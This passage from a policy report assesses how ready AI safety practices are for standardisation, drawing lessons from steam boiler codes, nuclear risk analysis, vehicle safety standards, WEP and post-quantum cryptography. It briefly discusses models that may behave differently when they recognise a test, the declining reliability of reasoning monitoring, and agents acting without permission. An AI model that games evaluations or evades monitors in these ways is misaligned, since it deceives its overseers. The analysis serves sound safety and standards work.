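Earlier revisions of safety frameworks raised the same difficulty. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that some commitments had become weaker, and that outsiders could not easily tell adaptation from weakening when companies did not explain their changes. Several developers also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry. SB 53 should help a little because it requires large developers to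 publicly justify material changes to their frameworks.

Competition explains the dropped pledge better than any advance in measurement does. No test result had shown that pausing is a poor safeguard. The problem was that rivals might not pause too, and a rule binding all of them would have reduced that risk. An early standard might therefore have helped, but only if the law had required it, because Anthropic could have stopped following a voluntary one.

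A committee could also have asked more of developers without waiting for new science. The median framework scored 18 per cent, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The scores measure written commitments, not how much safer such a company would be.

### Practices that have lasted

Documentation has changed in detail but not in purpose. In 2019, researchers proposed model cards, which are short accounts of a model's intended uses and limits. Developers still publish longer versions for new systems, including GPT-6 Astra. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that use remains uneven, and most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Good records also made the benchmark failures easier to correct. Epoch AI's change log, for instance, describes faults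 in two Tier 4 problems and how Epoch adjusted the affected models' scores.

Limits on access have lasted too. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and in September 2026 it offered Astra to a limited set of organisations before other customers. The released version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, and OpenAI planned to relax some restrictions later. A developer can loosen a limit when evidence improves, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. The long use of access limits shows that developers find them practical, but not how much harm they prevent.

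The value of incident reporting is easier to trace. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face incident to create a new test within weeks, and the October 2026 practices extended reporting to near-misses. A definition of "incident" written in 2023 might have covered only misuse by people and faults in ordinary software. The requirement to report incidents would still have been sound, but the committee would have had to widen the definition.

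Stating uncertainty also remains useful, but a score's margin of error can leave out faults in the benchmark itself. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro's score on the original Tier 4 as 19 per cent, plus or minus 6 points, which is too wide a range to rank it confidently above a model that scored 15. That range reflects only chance. Epoch AI had separately stated an error rate for the problems, and its first estimate was a sixth of the share that it eventually corrected or removed.

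These practices have lasted partly because they are loosely defined. A general duty to document a model can outlast almost any change in technology because it requires few specifics. The details of these practices have changed, much as the benchmarks did, which supports standardising the duty first and leaving the details to guidance.

| Practice | Adopted | Revised | Reason | Likely effect of an early standard |
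|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Abandoned by OpenAI, February 2026 | Faulty tests and exposure in training | Outdated before publication, or locked in by a faster document |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | OpenAI's recommendation withdrawn, July 2026 | About 30% of tasks broken | Harmful if it named the test, useful if it required audits |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Corrected June 2026, nearly solved by September | Errors in 19 of 50 problems, then rapid progress | A threshold that capable models might never reach |
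| Monitoring written reasoning | 2025 | Decline reported September 2026 | More control over reasoning and fewer written steps | False assurance, unless it required checks on each model |
| 10²⁵ compute threshold | 2024 | Open to amendment by the Commission | Compute tracks capability imperfectly | Wrong models covered if the figure were hard to change |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | Experience or competition, depending on the reading | Possibly beneficial if compulsory for all developers |
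| Documentation | 2019 | Details still changing | New uses and risks | Low risk if the required fields can change |
| Access limits | 2019 | Adjusted for each model | New capabilities | Low risk if developers can adjust the limits |
| Incident reporting | 2023 | Extended October 2026 | Agents caused incidents themselves | Useful duty, but too narrow a definition |
| Stated uncertainty | Before modern AI | Methods refined February 2026 | Error ranges left out some sources of error | Low risk if it allowed better methods |

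## How other engineering fields moved from research to standards

AI safety practices are only a few years old, so they cannot show the effects of a standard over decades. Steam boilers, nuclear risk analysis, road vehicles, wireless encryption and post-quantum cryptography have longer records. In each field, one can compare what engineers knew when they finalised a standard with what they learned afterwards.

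### Steam boilers

In the early nineteenth century, engineers began using steam at well above atmospheric pressure. This made engines more powerful, but many boilers exploded. Makers added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated, yet explosions kept increasing. Engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler, and operators could get more work done by overriding the devices. Explosions killed an estimated 2,562 people on American steamboats alone between 1816 and 1848. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprints an essay on the subject by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson.

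Those deaths led to an early example of pre-standardisation research. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia studied boiler explosions for six years, with the US government's first grant for technological research. Its reports disproved several popular theories, offered design guidelines and recommended a law. Congress passed an effective law for steamboats in 1852, but it didn't cover boilers in factories and locomotives.

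France had acted much sooner. As Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, recounts, the French government regulated steam boilers in 1823, before any had caused an accident in the country. It had only about 200 steam engines to deal with, while Britain already had thousands. An 1828 circular set the minimum thickness of a boiler's plates:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needed plates 10.2 mm thick. The formula used a safety factor of ten, twice what British engineers recommended, because the French authorities wanted boilers to stay strong as they wore out.

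British owners relied on inspection instead. From 1859, insurance companies sent engineers to inspect each insured boiler five times a year, including the inside once. French mining engineers came once a year and checked only the outside. In the 1860s, both countries had about six explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, but the insured British boilers had only about two. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, which would exaggerate the benefit of inspection. But the rate for all British boilers also fell from the 1870s, as inspection spread, which a difference between owners would not explain.

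Fressoz also gives rates for four countries between 1882 and 1892.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The United States had no safety standard for boilers on land in this period, which partly explains its high accident rate. Another reason is that many American boilers were cheap machines in remote sawmills, where hardly anyone supervised them.

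The French boiler rules had faults that more experience might have prevented. One rule required a lock on the second safety valve to keep workers from tampering with it, but the lock also stopped anyone from checking whether the valve had stuck. According to an 1830 manual, compliance protected owners legally even though most accidents came from poor maintenance. The government dropped the thickness rule in 1865, after 37 years, and later required yearly inspections inside and out.

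Fressoz argues that the boiler rules did not hold back innovation. They may have encouraged it, because a narrow tube needs thinner walls than a wide drum. The French engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water in tubes, advertised it as explosion-proof and sold it abroad.

American engineers began with private guidance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company wrote specifications in 1888, and a manufacturers' association adopted them the next year, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) dates the explosion to 20 March, while the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) dates it to 10 March and gives the toll as 58 dead and 117 injured.

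Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory. The rules were brief and set pressure limits, such as 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. In 1911, ASME appointed a committee to write fuller rules, which it delivered in February 1915 as the 1914 edition of the Boiler Code.

The committee had plenty of practical evidence. Fitch reports in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects in American boilers between 1906 and 1915, and judged a little over a tenth of them dangerous. Steelmakers could also measure the strength of their plates. But nobody had a good theory of how a small crack grows until a plate breaks. The first such theory appeared in the early 1920s, and engineers took decades to apply it widely.

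The Code dealt with this gap by adding a margin. It calculated the highest working pressure of a cylindrical boiler as

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

where S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted joint as a share of the solid plate's, R the inside radius and F the factor of safety, which was 5 for new boilers. Take half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a joint 80 per cent as strong as the plate, and a radius of 30 inches. In theory this boiler would burst at 733 pounds per square inch, but the Code allowed only 147. The difference covered corrosion, hidden cracks, bad workmanship and anything else that engineers could not calculate.

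The committee also wrote rules that industry could accept. In its report, reproduced in the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), it explained that it had avoided "departing too widely from present practice". It asked for a permanent committee to meet at least every two years and revise the rules. Some manufacturers and railway managers still objected, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

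California's draft orders adopted the Code with some changes. Owners could keep an older boiler if it passed a thorough inspection. A new boiler without ASME's stamp would need a joint inspection and a safety factor of at least six, which gave manufacturers a reason to follow the Code. Other states had their own rules and stamps, and an advocate of uniform laws recalled seeing a boiler with 22 stamps. State inspectors formed the National Board in 1919 to replace these separate systems with one code, one inspector and one stamp.

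Boiler accidents became much rarer, though nobody kept consistent figures throughout. The boiler insurer Hartford counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* counts 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels across North America in the ten years to about 2001, or about 13 a year.

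The Code does not account for all of this improvement. Electric motors also replaced many factory engines, welding replaced rivets, and steel improved. Fitch noticed fewer locomotive explosions within a few years of federal rules on locomotive design and inspection, but he had only a year or two of figures. Overall, there is good evidence that inspection and simple rules saved lives, but it does not show how many the 1914 Code saved.

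ASME's boiler code grew from 114 pages to more than 16,000 by 2001, so publishing it early did not prevent later changes. Laws that cite the code can still fall behind it. For example, the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR 2.00* adopts the 2019 edition by name, although ASME issues a new edition every two years.

### Nuclear risk analysis

Severe reactor accidents were very rare, so nuclear engineers could not learn from thousands of failures as boiler inspectors had. The US Atomic Energy Commission therefore asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to lead a study that would calculate the risk of such accidents from the failure rates of individual parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating reactors, published the final Reactor Safety Study in October 1975.

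The method starts with an event such as a broken pipe or a power cut and follows each way the safety systems could work or fail. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail together one time in 10,000, and the plant loses all power about once in 100,000 years. But if a tenth of the failures have a cause that disables both generators, such as bad fuel, they fail together slightly more than one time in 1,000. The plant then loses all power about once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as if the failures were independent.

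The study analysed two reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In September 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general approach but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group's criticisms included the statistics and the treatment of failures with shared causes, and it could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary, which had presented the risk as tiny compared with everyday risks.

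Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, although the Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as larger contributors to risk. The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though its overall risk estimate was unreliable, and regulators might have benefited from using the ranking sooner.

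The NRC then let the method develop through guidance for more than 20 years.

| Year | Document or step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Procedures guide from two engineering societies, which the NRC published | A common description of the available methods |
| 1988 | NRC request to every plant | A search for each plant's own weaknesses |
| 1990 | NRC study of five reactors | Better data and a fuller treatment of uncertainty |
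| 1995 | NRC policy statement | Wider use of the method, alongside existing safety rules |
| 1998 | Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Limits on how much a plant change may add to risk |
| 2002 | ASME standard | Requirements for the quality of an analysis |

The 1998 guide shows how regulators used uncertain numbers. It treats a change to a plant as very small if the change adds less than one in a million per year to the estimated chance of core damage. A favourable number alone is not enough, because regulators also have to consider safety margins and whether several independent barriers remain.

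By 2002, ASME's committee could draw on analyses of nearly every American nuclear plant. Its standard states what an analysis must cover, at three levels of detail, and requires a review by outside experts. It mostly lets the analyst choose the calculation method. The first edition did not cover fires or earthquakes. The NRC accepted it for trial use in 2004, with reservations. ASME and the American Nuclear Society later combined their standards into one with a wider scope.

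This slow path kept the 1975 estimate from becoming a fixed requirement, but it also meant that for two decades plants produced analyses of uneven quality, which regulators had to judge case by case. Even a mature method can leave something out. Most risk analyses had looked at one reactor at a time, but at Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors at once.

### Road vehicles

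Car makers already had a standard for faulty electronics, ISO 26262, when they began to sell cars that could brake and steer by themselves. These cars created a different problem, because a system can cause a crash even when every part works as designed. For example, a working camera may still fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers use the term "safety of the intended functionality" for the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings.

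In March 2018, for example, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

ISO published its first document on the subject, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019. The committee had engineering experience with driver assistance but little public evidence about how well its recommended process worked. It chose a publicly available specification (PAS), which can remain in force for at most six years, and aimed the text mainly at systems that assist a human driver. The committee warned that more automated cars might need additional measures.

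The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in June 2022 and was more than three times as long.

| | ISO/PAS 21448 (2019) | ISO 21448 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mainly driver assistance | All levels of driving automation |
| After sale | Little detail | A separate clause on monitoring vehicles in use |
| Causes of unsafe behaviour | Shortcomings in performance and foreseeable misuse | A clearer distinction between an incomplete specification and inadequate performance |
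| Length | 54 pages | 181 pages |

The clause on monitoring is the most important addition for AI, because developers will not find every dangerous situation before they sell a car and so have to keep looking. The committee does not appear to have published which changes came from companies' trial use and which from its own discussions. The case therefore shows that a committee can improve a provisional text within three years, but it is weaker evidence that the trial caused the improvement.

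Regulators began to rely on ISO/PAS 21448 while its committee still regarded it as provisional. In June 2020, a United Nations rule on automated lane keeping required the assessors of such systems to be competent in ISO/PAS 21448. This made the document part of type approval, the procedure by which authorities allow a car model on the road.

ISO used the same route for AI in vehicles when it published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. The document covers the development of AI components over their whole life, including the choice of training data, and connects this work to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO has until the end of 2030 to convert or withdraw it. The systems it covers have a defined task, such as recognising road signs, so their risks are easier to list than those of a general-purpose model.

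### Wireless encryption

The first Wi-Fi standard, IEEE 802.11, appeared in 1997 and included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). WEP was meant to make a wireless network about as private as a wired one, but within four years researchers had shown that it did not.

WEP combines each packet of data with a stream of apparently random bits. A cipher called RC4 generates the stream from a secret key and a 24-bit number, which the sender transmits unencrypted with the packet. If two packets use the same number, they also use the same stream. An eavesdropper can combine the two packets so that the stream cancels out, and what remains often reveals the contents of both.

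A 24-bit number has only about 16.8 million possible values. If a device picks them at random, the chance of a repeat passes 50 per cent after about 4,800 packets. If it counts upwards, a busy network sending 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits per second uses every value in about five hours and has to start reusing them. Longer keys do not help, because the number is still 24 bits.

Jesse Walker, an engineer at Intel, described the problem in October 2000. Early in 2001, Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner published practical attacks, including a way to alter packets without detection. In August, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed how to recover the secret key, and free software soon let anyone do it.

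Cryptographers had known for decades that reusing a keystream is dangerous, so the committee needed more people who knew the existing science, rather than new research, to avoid the mistake. The process was formally open, but few cryptographers took part. Borisov and his colleagues concluded that the designers should have reused proven designs and invited public review. This was an avoidable error in the sense that Liebowitz and Margolis use in their work on lock-in.

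Replacing WEP took much longer than breaking it. Millions of devices contained chips built for RC4, and many were too weak to run a better cipher. In 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, therefore introduced WPA, a temporary replacement that many older devices could run after a software update. IEEE approved a stronger method in June 2004, and the Wi-Fi Alliance required it for certifying new products from March 2006. But a shop with one old scanner that supported only WEP might leave its whole network on WEP.

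The delay harmed some companies. In 2005, thieves entered the systems of the American retailer TJX through a shop's weakly protected wireless network and stole the details of at least 45.7 million payment cards. By 2007, researchers could recover a WEP key in under a minute. The payment card industry told merchants to stop using WEP by the end of June 2010, nine years after the attacks on WEP became public and six years after IEEE approved the stronger replacement.

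### Post-quantum cryptography

A large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built one powerful enough, but an attacker can record messages today and decrypt them later. NIST therefore wanted replacements ready well in advance, and in December 2016 it invited cryptographers worldwide to submit designs.

NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. It published them all with reference software, and anyone could try to break them. The designers of rival schemes had the skill and the incentive to find weaknesses.

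| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Deadline for submissions |
| January 2019 | 26 candidates remain |
| July 2020 | 7 finalists and 8 alternates remain |
| February 2022 | Ward Beullens breaks Rainbow, a finalist |
| July 2022 | NIST selects four schemes and keeps four others, including SIKE, for further study |
| July 2022 | Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru break SIKE |
| August 2023 | NIST publishes three draft standards for comment |
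| August 2024 | NIST publishes three final standards |

Rainbow was a digital signature method from 2005. Beullens recovered a secret key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a key exchange method, built on an idea from 2011. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to break its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

Rainbow and SIKE had both survived more than ten years of study and reached a late round of NIST's selection process. If NIST had standardised all seven of its 2020 finalists, it would have approved Rainbow. Finding the faults in 2022 did little harm by comparison, because few people depended on either scheme. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, but combined it with conventional encryption, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the data.

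NIST also planned for the possibility that its choices were wrong. Two of the three final standards rely on related mathematical problems, and the third relies on a different, older foundation. In March 2025, NIST chose another scheme, HQC, as a backup for key exchange. The standards are too new for anyone to know how well this approach will work. Researchers have already found that some software for one of the winning schemes leaked information about the key through its running time, which a review of the mathematics would not have revealed.

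The open competition took almost eight years, and attackers could record traffic throughout. Companies now face a long transition too. NIST has proposed to disallow the older methods after 2035, more than ten years after the standards came out.

### A comparison of the five cases

The table measures time from an early result or document that led directly to each standard. Another starting point would give different figures.

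| Case | Time from first result to standard | Independent testing beforehand | Ease of revision | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | About 80 years, from the Franklin Institute's experiments to the 1914 Code | Experiments and decades of inspections | Easy for new boilers, slow for old ones | Explosions, usually at one site |
| Nuclear risk analysis | 27 years, from the 1975 study | Expert reviews and studies of many plants | Fairly easy for calculations, hard for plants | Rare but very large accidents |
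| Road vehicles | 3 years, from PAS to full standard | Trial use by companies, with few public results | Easy during the PAS stage | Crashes that one design can repeat in many cars |
| Wireless encryption | 3 years, from the publication of the RC4 cipher in 1994 | Almost none by outside cryptographers | Hard, because old devices could not run the replacement | Theft of data on any network that used it |
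| Post-quantum cryptography | 19 years, from the mathematical problem behind the main scheme | Seven years of public attacks | Hard once software and devices depend on it | Exposure of private data worldwide |

WEP and post-quantum cryptography make the most useful comparison because both are cryptographic standards. The WEP committee published a method that few specialists had examined, and outsiders broke it after millions of people had bought products that used it. For post-quantum cryptography, NIST had outsiders attack the candidate algorithms before it standardised any of them. NIST also had more time and could learn from cases like WEP, but the timing of the attacks largely explains why the faults in WEP did so much more harm than those in the post-quantum candidates.

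Speed alone does not explain why some standards turned out better than others. WEP and the vehicle standard took about the same time, but the vehicle committee labelled its first text as provisional and set a deadline for replacing it. A provisional label would have helped WEP less, because companies would still have built the method into chips. Boilers have the same weakness, since a new edition of the Code does not change old boilers, and keeping those safe depends on inspection.

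These cases are well known because something went notably right or wrong, so they can show how a standard succeeds or fails but not how often either happens.

### Limits of the analogy with AI

AI developers lack a settled theory of why models fail, as boiler engineers once did. Boiler failures, however, were easy to recognise and frequent enough to count. In the 1880s, about 200 American boilers exploded each year, and each explosion left wreckage to examine. An AI model can give harmful help or hide a fault without anyone noticing, and the most serious accidents that researchers worry about have not happened. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear power, except that nuclear engineers could measure how often a pump or a valve failed.

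Boiler makers guarded against unknown weaknesses mainly by limiting the working pressure to a fifth of the boiler's estimated bursting pressure. This worked because strength and pressure are measured on the same scale, so the makers could leave a margin between them. AI safety has no comparable scale. A model that refuses 99.8 per cent of dangerous requests fails a fifth as often as one that refuses 99 per cent, but it is not five times safer if an attacker needs only one success and can try thousands of times.

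Engineers can also keep a dangerous system simple enough to check. In the IEEE PSES essay, Leveson contrasts two computerised shutdown systems for nuclear plants. The Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of code, and its makers could verify it with formal methods. The British one had about 100,000 lines, too many for the verification methods of the time. Developers of large language models cannot apply the Canadian approach to the model itself, which has billions of learned numbers, but they can apply it to the software around the model, such as the program that decides which files an agent may open.

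AI also changes faster than nuclear plants, whose basic design hardly changed during the 27 years the nuclear standard took. Model developers replace their products several times a year, and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Pro five months after recommending it. A committee that waited for evidence as complete as ASME had in 2002 would be studying models that nobody used any more. The three years that the vehicle standard took are a more realistic target, though still long for AI.

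Unlike a boiler plate, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a close engineering parallel, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road, where some cars emitted many times the legal limit. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process.

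Measuring behaviour in ordinary use should also help with AI, but it will probably be harder to apply, because Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into software, where investigators could eventually find it. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet read its learned parameters the way they read code.

Cryptographers have more experience than other engineers with opponents who adapt, but their open competitions do not transfer completely to AI safety. A cryptographer who breaks a scheme can prove it by producing the key, whereas people who test AI often disagree about whether an answer was harmful. A good cipher stays secure when it is published, but publishing a safety test may put its questions into training data. Evaluators could keep the questions private, as NIST's testing programme does, and publish the method for outsiders to attack.

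AI developers have borrowed the safety case from these older fields. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. Recent proposals for frontier AI show how easily a borrowed practice can lose its substance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that most of the proposals it examines justify a model only at the end of development, by arguing that tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. The paper contrasts this with aerospace, where an aircraft's safety comes from decisions made throughout its design rather than from the absence of crashes in tests.

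Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn the arguments in AI safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case should change as the system and its use change. As with documentation, a committee could standardise the duty to produce a safety case before it standardises the details. But Feakins and colleagues argue from established practice in other fields and do not show that a fuller safety case would have prevented an AI accident. Some dependence on late testing is also unavoidable in AI, because a developer who changes the training data often has to test the finished model to learn the effect, whereas an aircraft designer can predict what a stronger wing will do.

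The history of boilers is still the best evidence that standards can come before a complete theory. Inspectors could find a crack and take the boiler out of service without knowing how cracks grow. Comparable rules for AI could make some of the US agencies' October 2026 practices compulsory, such as limiting an agent's access and shutting it down after an incident. Such rules limit the damage from a failure without requiring anyone to predict its cause. They protect less against a model that can get around the limits, or one whose weights anyone can download. The French lock on the safety valve also shows that even a simple device needs testing before it becomes compulsory.

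## Judging whether a practice is ready for a standard

In its 2024 plan for AI standards, NIST placed 14 topics in three tiers.

| Tier | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology; testing methods and metrics; origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; information that developers and users share about systems and data; training data practices; incident response plans |
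| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Energy and other resources that models consume; conformity assessment; test datasets |
| Needed, but requiring foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; division of work between people and AI; performance of AI hardware |

A topic needed only one mature sub-topic to enter the top tier. Under digital content, for example, NIST thought recording a file's history in its metadata might be ready, but wanted more study of watermarks and ways to detect synthetic content.

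Testing had the longest list of exceptions. NIST thought committees could already standardise ways to demonstrate construct validity and to test for bias. It wanted more work in four areas that cover much of AI safety testing: red teaming, testing how AI affects people in realistic settings, measuring whether safeguards work, and identifying which methods suit safety risks.

Eighteen months later, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". This fits poorly with the plan, where NIST had called the sub-topic of demonstrating validity ready.

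Both statements can be true. Psychologists have worked on construct validity since the 1950s, so a committee could describe how to demonstrate it even if few AI evaluators do so consistently. But judging by its criteria, NIST seems to have ranked testing higher partly because of need. Three of the four criteria are whether experts recognise a need, whether international participation would help, and whether a prompt standard would have more effect. The fourth concerns the science, and a topic can meet it if the scientific work exists "or can be enhanced".

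Some of the research NIST cited in support was also unfinished. It included an ISO and IEC specification that was still a new project and NIST's own AI 200-2, which had not yet appeared. The first public draft under that number, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), came out two years after the plan.

NIST itself listed the exceptions where the science is weak, but its label combines "urgently needed" with "ready", so readers can easily miss them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) lists shared testing practices among NIST's ready topics without mentioning the gaps. Rating need and maturity separately would avoid this. Red teaming would rate high on need and low on maturity, which is a reason to fund research rather than start drafting a standard.

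### A checklist for readiness

The record of AI testing and of older engineering fields suggests six questions for a committee to ask.

1. Can experts define the property, and does the practice really measure or control it? The Network's Telugu tests, which counted irrelevant answers as harmless, would fail this question.
2. Do independent testers get similar results? Without that, a pass mark means little, as the ISO 5725 example showed.
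3. Does the practice reduce harm? Insured British boilers, which engineers inspected regularly, exploded less often than others. Comparable evidence is rare even outside AI. NIST observes that research on the effects of standards mostly looks at particular examples, such as an estimate that its encryption standard had an economic impact of $250 billion over 20 years. That figure measures money rather than safety.
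4. Does it keep working on new models? Roberts and Ziosi heard from their interviewees that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after someone issues it, because developers keep changing the models.
5. Has it survived attempts to break it? WEP had hardly faced any when it became a standard, whereas SIKE failed before NIST could approve it.
6. Can an auditor check it? In its outline of a testing standard, NIST warns that evaluators cannot turn some objectives into testable criteria.

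A committee can start writing before all six answers are positive. If nobody can show that a practice works, it needs research. Guidance suits a practice that people can describe and use, but whose results still depend heavily on judgement. A technical specification makes sense once different organisations can try the practice in the same way, even if they don't yet know how closely their results will agree. A full standard should wait until those results do agree and there are signs that the practice will outlast current models.

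The question about harm should be applied with some flexibility. Hardly any AI safety practice has direct evidence that it prevents accidents, so a committee that insisted on such evidence would publish almost nothing. A rule about keeping records can do without it, because a mistake there does little damage. A test that the law treats as proof of safety should have much stronger evidence behind it because, as in the timing model, the damage from a wrong practice matters as much as the chance that it is wrong.

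A practice that is not ready for a standard may need something other than more science. In their 2026 survey of open problems in frontier AI risk management, Ziosi and colleagues classify each problem as a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation of something experts already agree on. Of the ten problems they list in the planning stage, where a developer sets its scope, objectives and risk limits, five are conflicts with established risk management and five are failures of implementation. None is a lack of scientific consensus, so further laboratory work alone is unlikely to solve them.

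A committee should not measure readiness by counting open problems. Ziosi and colleagues point out in their survey that an area may have few known problems only because researchers have not studied it closely enough to find them.

### Six practices

The table applies the checklist to six practices as they stood in early December 2026. "Untested" means no published study appears to have examined the question. The ratings and recommendations are judgements, and a reader who weighs the evidence differently could reasonably move several of them by one step.

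| Practice | Valid | Testers agree | Reduces harm | Stable | Survives attack | Auditable | Recommended document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical reporting | Yes | Yes | Untested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full standard |
| Incident report formats | Partly | Untested | Partly | Partly | Untested | Partly | Technical specification |
| Automated capability tests | Partly | Partly | Untested | Partly | Partly | Yes | Technical specification, for the procedure only |
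| Agent tests | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly | Guidance |
| Capability thresholds | Partly | Untested | Untested | Partly | No | Partly | Guidance |
| Reasoning monitoring | Partly | Untested | Untested | No | Partly | Partly | Research |

Statistical reporting is the practice most ready for a standard. A standard could require evaluators to state how many items and runs they used, whether the score describes only the benchmark or similar tasks in general, and how uncertain the score is. The basic mathematics is older than AI, and an auditor with the logs can repeat the calculation. Newer methods, such as mixed models, can stay in guidance. The main danger is that a narrow margin of error makes a faulty benchmark look trustworthy. If a trial showed that readers often make this mistake, the committee should go back to a technical specification and rewrite the reporting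 rules.

Incident reports are most useful when everyone fills in the same fields, because analysts can then combine them. Some fields should last for years, including the system's version, its permissions, what it did and whom it affected. Defining an incident is harder. In 2024 NIST pointed to work on defining AI incidents by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, but the US agencies' definition of an agent control incident dates only from October 2026. Several organisations could test that definition by classifying the same 50 anonymised cases. Close agreement would justify a full standard, while disagreement over what "uninstructed" means would be a reason to return to guidance. Auditors would still struggle to find unreported incidents.

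For automated capability tests, the testing procedure is more mature than the benchmarks. A technical specification could cover test protocols, transcript review, separate items for tuning and final scoring, and audits of the tasks. It should not name a benchmark, because SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro lost their value so quickly. If several laboratories followed the procedure on two generations of models and their scores stayed within an agreed margin of each other, the specification could become a full standard. If their scores still differed by as much as the three institutes' did on SQuAD2.0, it should go back to guidance.

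A more basic problem with agent tests is that people disagree about what an agent may do. In slides for an April webinar on AI agents, NIST (2026) listed research on measuring agents alongside its standards work, so the two are going on at the same time. A committee could make progress sooner by starting with a narrow class of behaviour. Whether an agent entered a system without the system owner's permission is usually a question of fact, unlike whether it should have sent personal data to a doctor. If graders at different institutes agreed on such cases, a technical specification for that class could come before one for agents in general.

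Capability thresholds are common in safety frameworks, but unlike the limits used in aviation, they give little indication of how likely harm is. Ziosi and colleagues add that they are poorly suited to risks that do not show up in a model's performance, such as those to fundamental rights.

The marginal approach, in which developers judge a new model against existing ones, can also weaken a threshold. If each new model is allowed to carry 10 per cent more risk than the one before, the tenth successor could carry about 2.6 times the original risk, even though every model passed.

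Another objection, made by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, concerns the tests that trigger a threshold. They reviewed five developers' frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 and argue that several treat a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability, and that none adequately allows for tests that miss a dangerous capability.

Nobody can say how reassuring a negative test result is without knowing the test's miss rate. Suppose experts see a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and the test misses such a capability 20 per cent of the time but never raises a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance falls to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2 per cent. With a miss rate of 60 per cent, it falls only to 0.06 / 0.96, or about 6 per cent.

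Collman and colleagues write for MIRI, a research institute, and believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. Their point about missed capabilities does not depend on that belief. But several of the frameworks have changed since their review, and their demand for a number on every risk, including unknown ones, would produce many guesses. Guidance could ask developers to publish miss rates and the reasoning that links each threshold to harm. If independent experts with the same evidence then reached similar risk estimates, a committee could start writing a technical specification.

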